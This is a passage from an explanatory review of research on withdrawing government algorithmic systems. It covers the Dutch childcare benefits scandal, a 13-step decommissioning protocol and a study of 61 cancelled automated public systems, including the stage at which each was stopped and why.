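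From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, with dual nationality as one of its risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, and later that year fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

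This is strong evidence of lasting harm, distrust and unsettled responsibility. We learn little from it about the other three types, in which staff lose skills, records stay contaminated or procedures outlive the software. For those, Frimpong relies mostly on plausible mechanisms and earlier research on automation. The algorithm's effects are also difficult to separate from those of the harsh repayment policy around it.

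Frimpong's decommissioning protocol has 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. The organisation records why it is withdrawing the system, preserves its outputs and decision logs, and reviews past incidents. It then checks its data, procedures, staff skills and treatment of the people affected. The other steps cover appeals and compensation, a named person responsible for the remaining risks, repairs, public communication and lessons for future purchases. Each step lists the documents an auditor should expect to find.

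An organisation that followed the protocol honestly could produce much of the evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Frimpong therefore doubts that many would adopt it voluntarily, and suggests that regulators or large customers require it. Frimpong also suggests legal protection for candid reporting, as in aviation. The protection would have to be narrow, or it could stop victims from using the records the protocol preserves.

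The protocol and its indicators have not yet been validated, so an auditor can't yet say how much debris is normal or whether following the 13 steps reduces it. Frimpong leaves it to future research to validate the indicators and combine them into an index.

### Public systems that governments cancelled

In *Automating Public Services*, a larger study of withdrawals by the Data Justice Lab research group, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that had been paused or cancelled in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America. They searched public sources and asked experts in each country, then examined 12 cases in detail and interviewed 23 people.

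| Stage at which the system was stopped | Systems |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot or test | 9 |
| After it came into use | 31 |
| Banned or suspended in advance | 18 |

The most common factor was the government's own doubt that a system worked, which played a part in 31 of the 61 decisions. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Many decisions had several causes. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge.

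These findings support Frimpong's view that outside pressure matters, though many agencies also stopped systems because the results disappointed them. They also suggest that debris won't be equally common everywhere. A system stopped during development has had little chance to change how staff work, while one used for years to assess benefit claims may have changed their work a great deal.

The 61 cases aren't a representative sample. Redden and colleagues could include only cancellations they could find, and governments had few public registers of such systems in 2020, when the team did the research, so quiet withdrawals are probably underrepresented. Just over half of the cases came from policing and law, partly because many authorities had stopped using facial recognition.

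The study focused mainly on why governments stopped using these systems, so its counts don't measure what remained afterwards. But its case studies offer places to look, including Australia's "robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments, Michigan's automated fraud checks on unemployment claims and a risk assessment tool used by police in Durham, England. Researchers could return to the 31 systems that had been in use and check whether old risk scores are still in people's files and whether staff still follow procedures written around them. Comparing these agencies with similar ones that never used such a system would help separate the software's effects from those of the policies it served.
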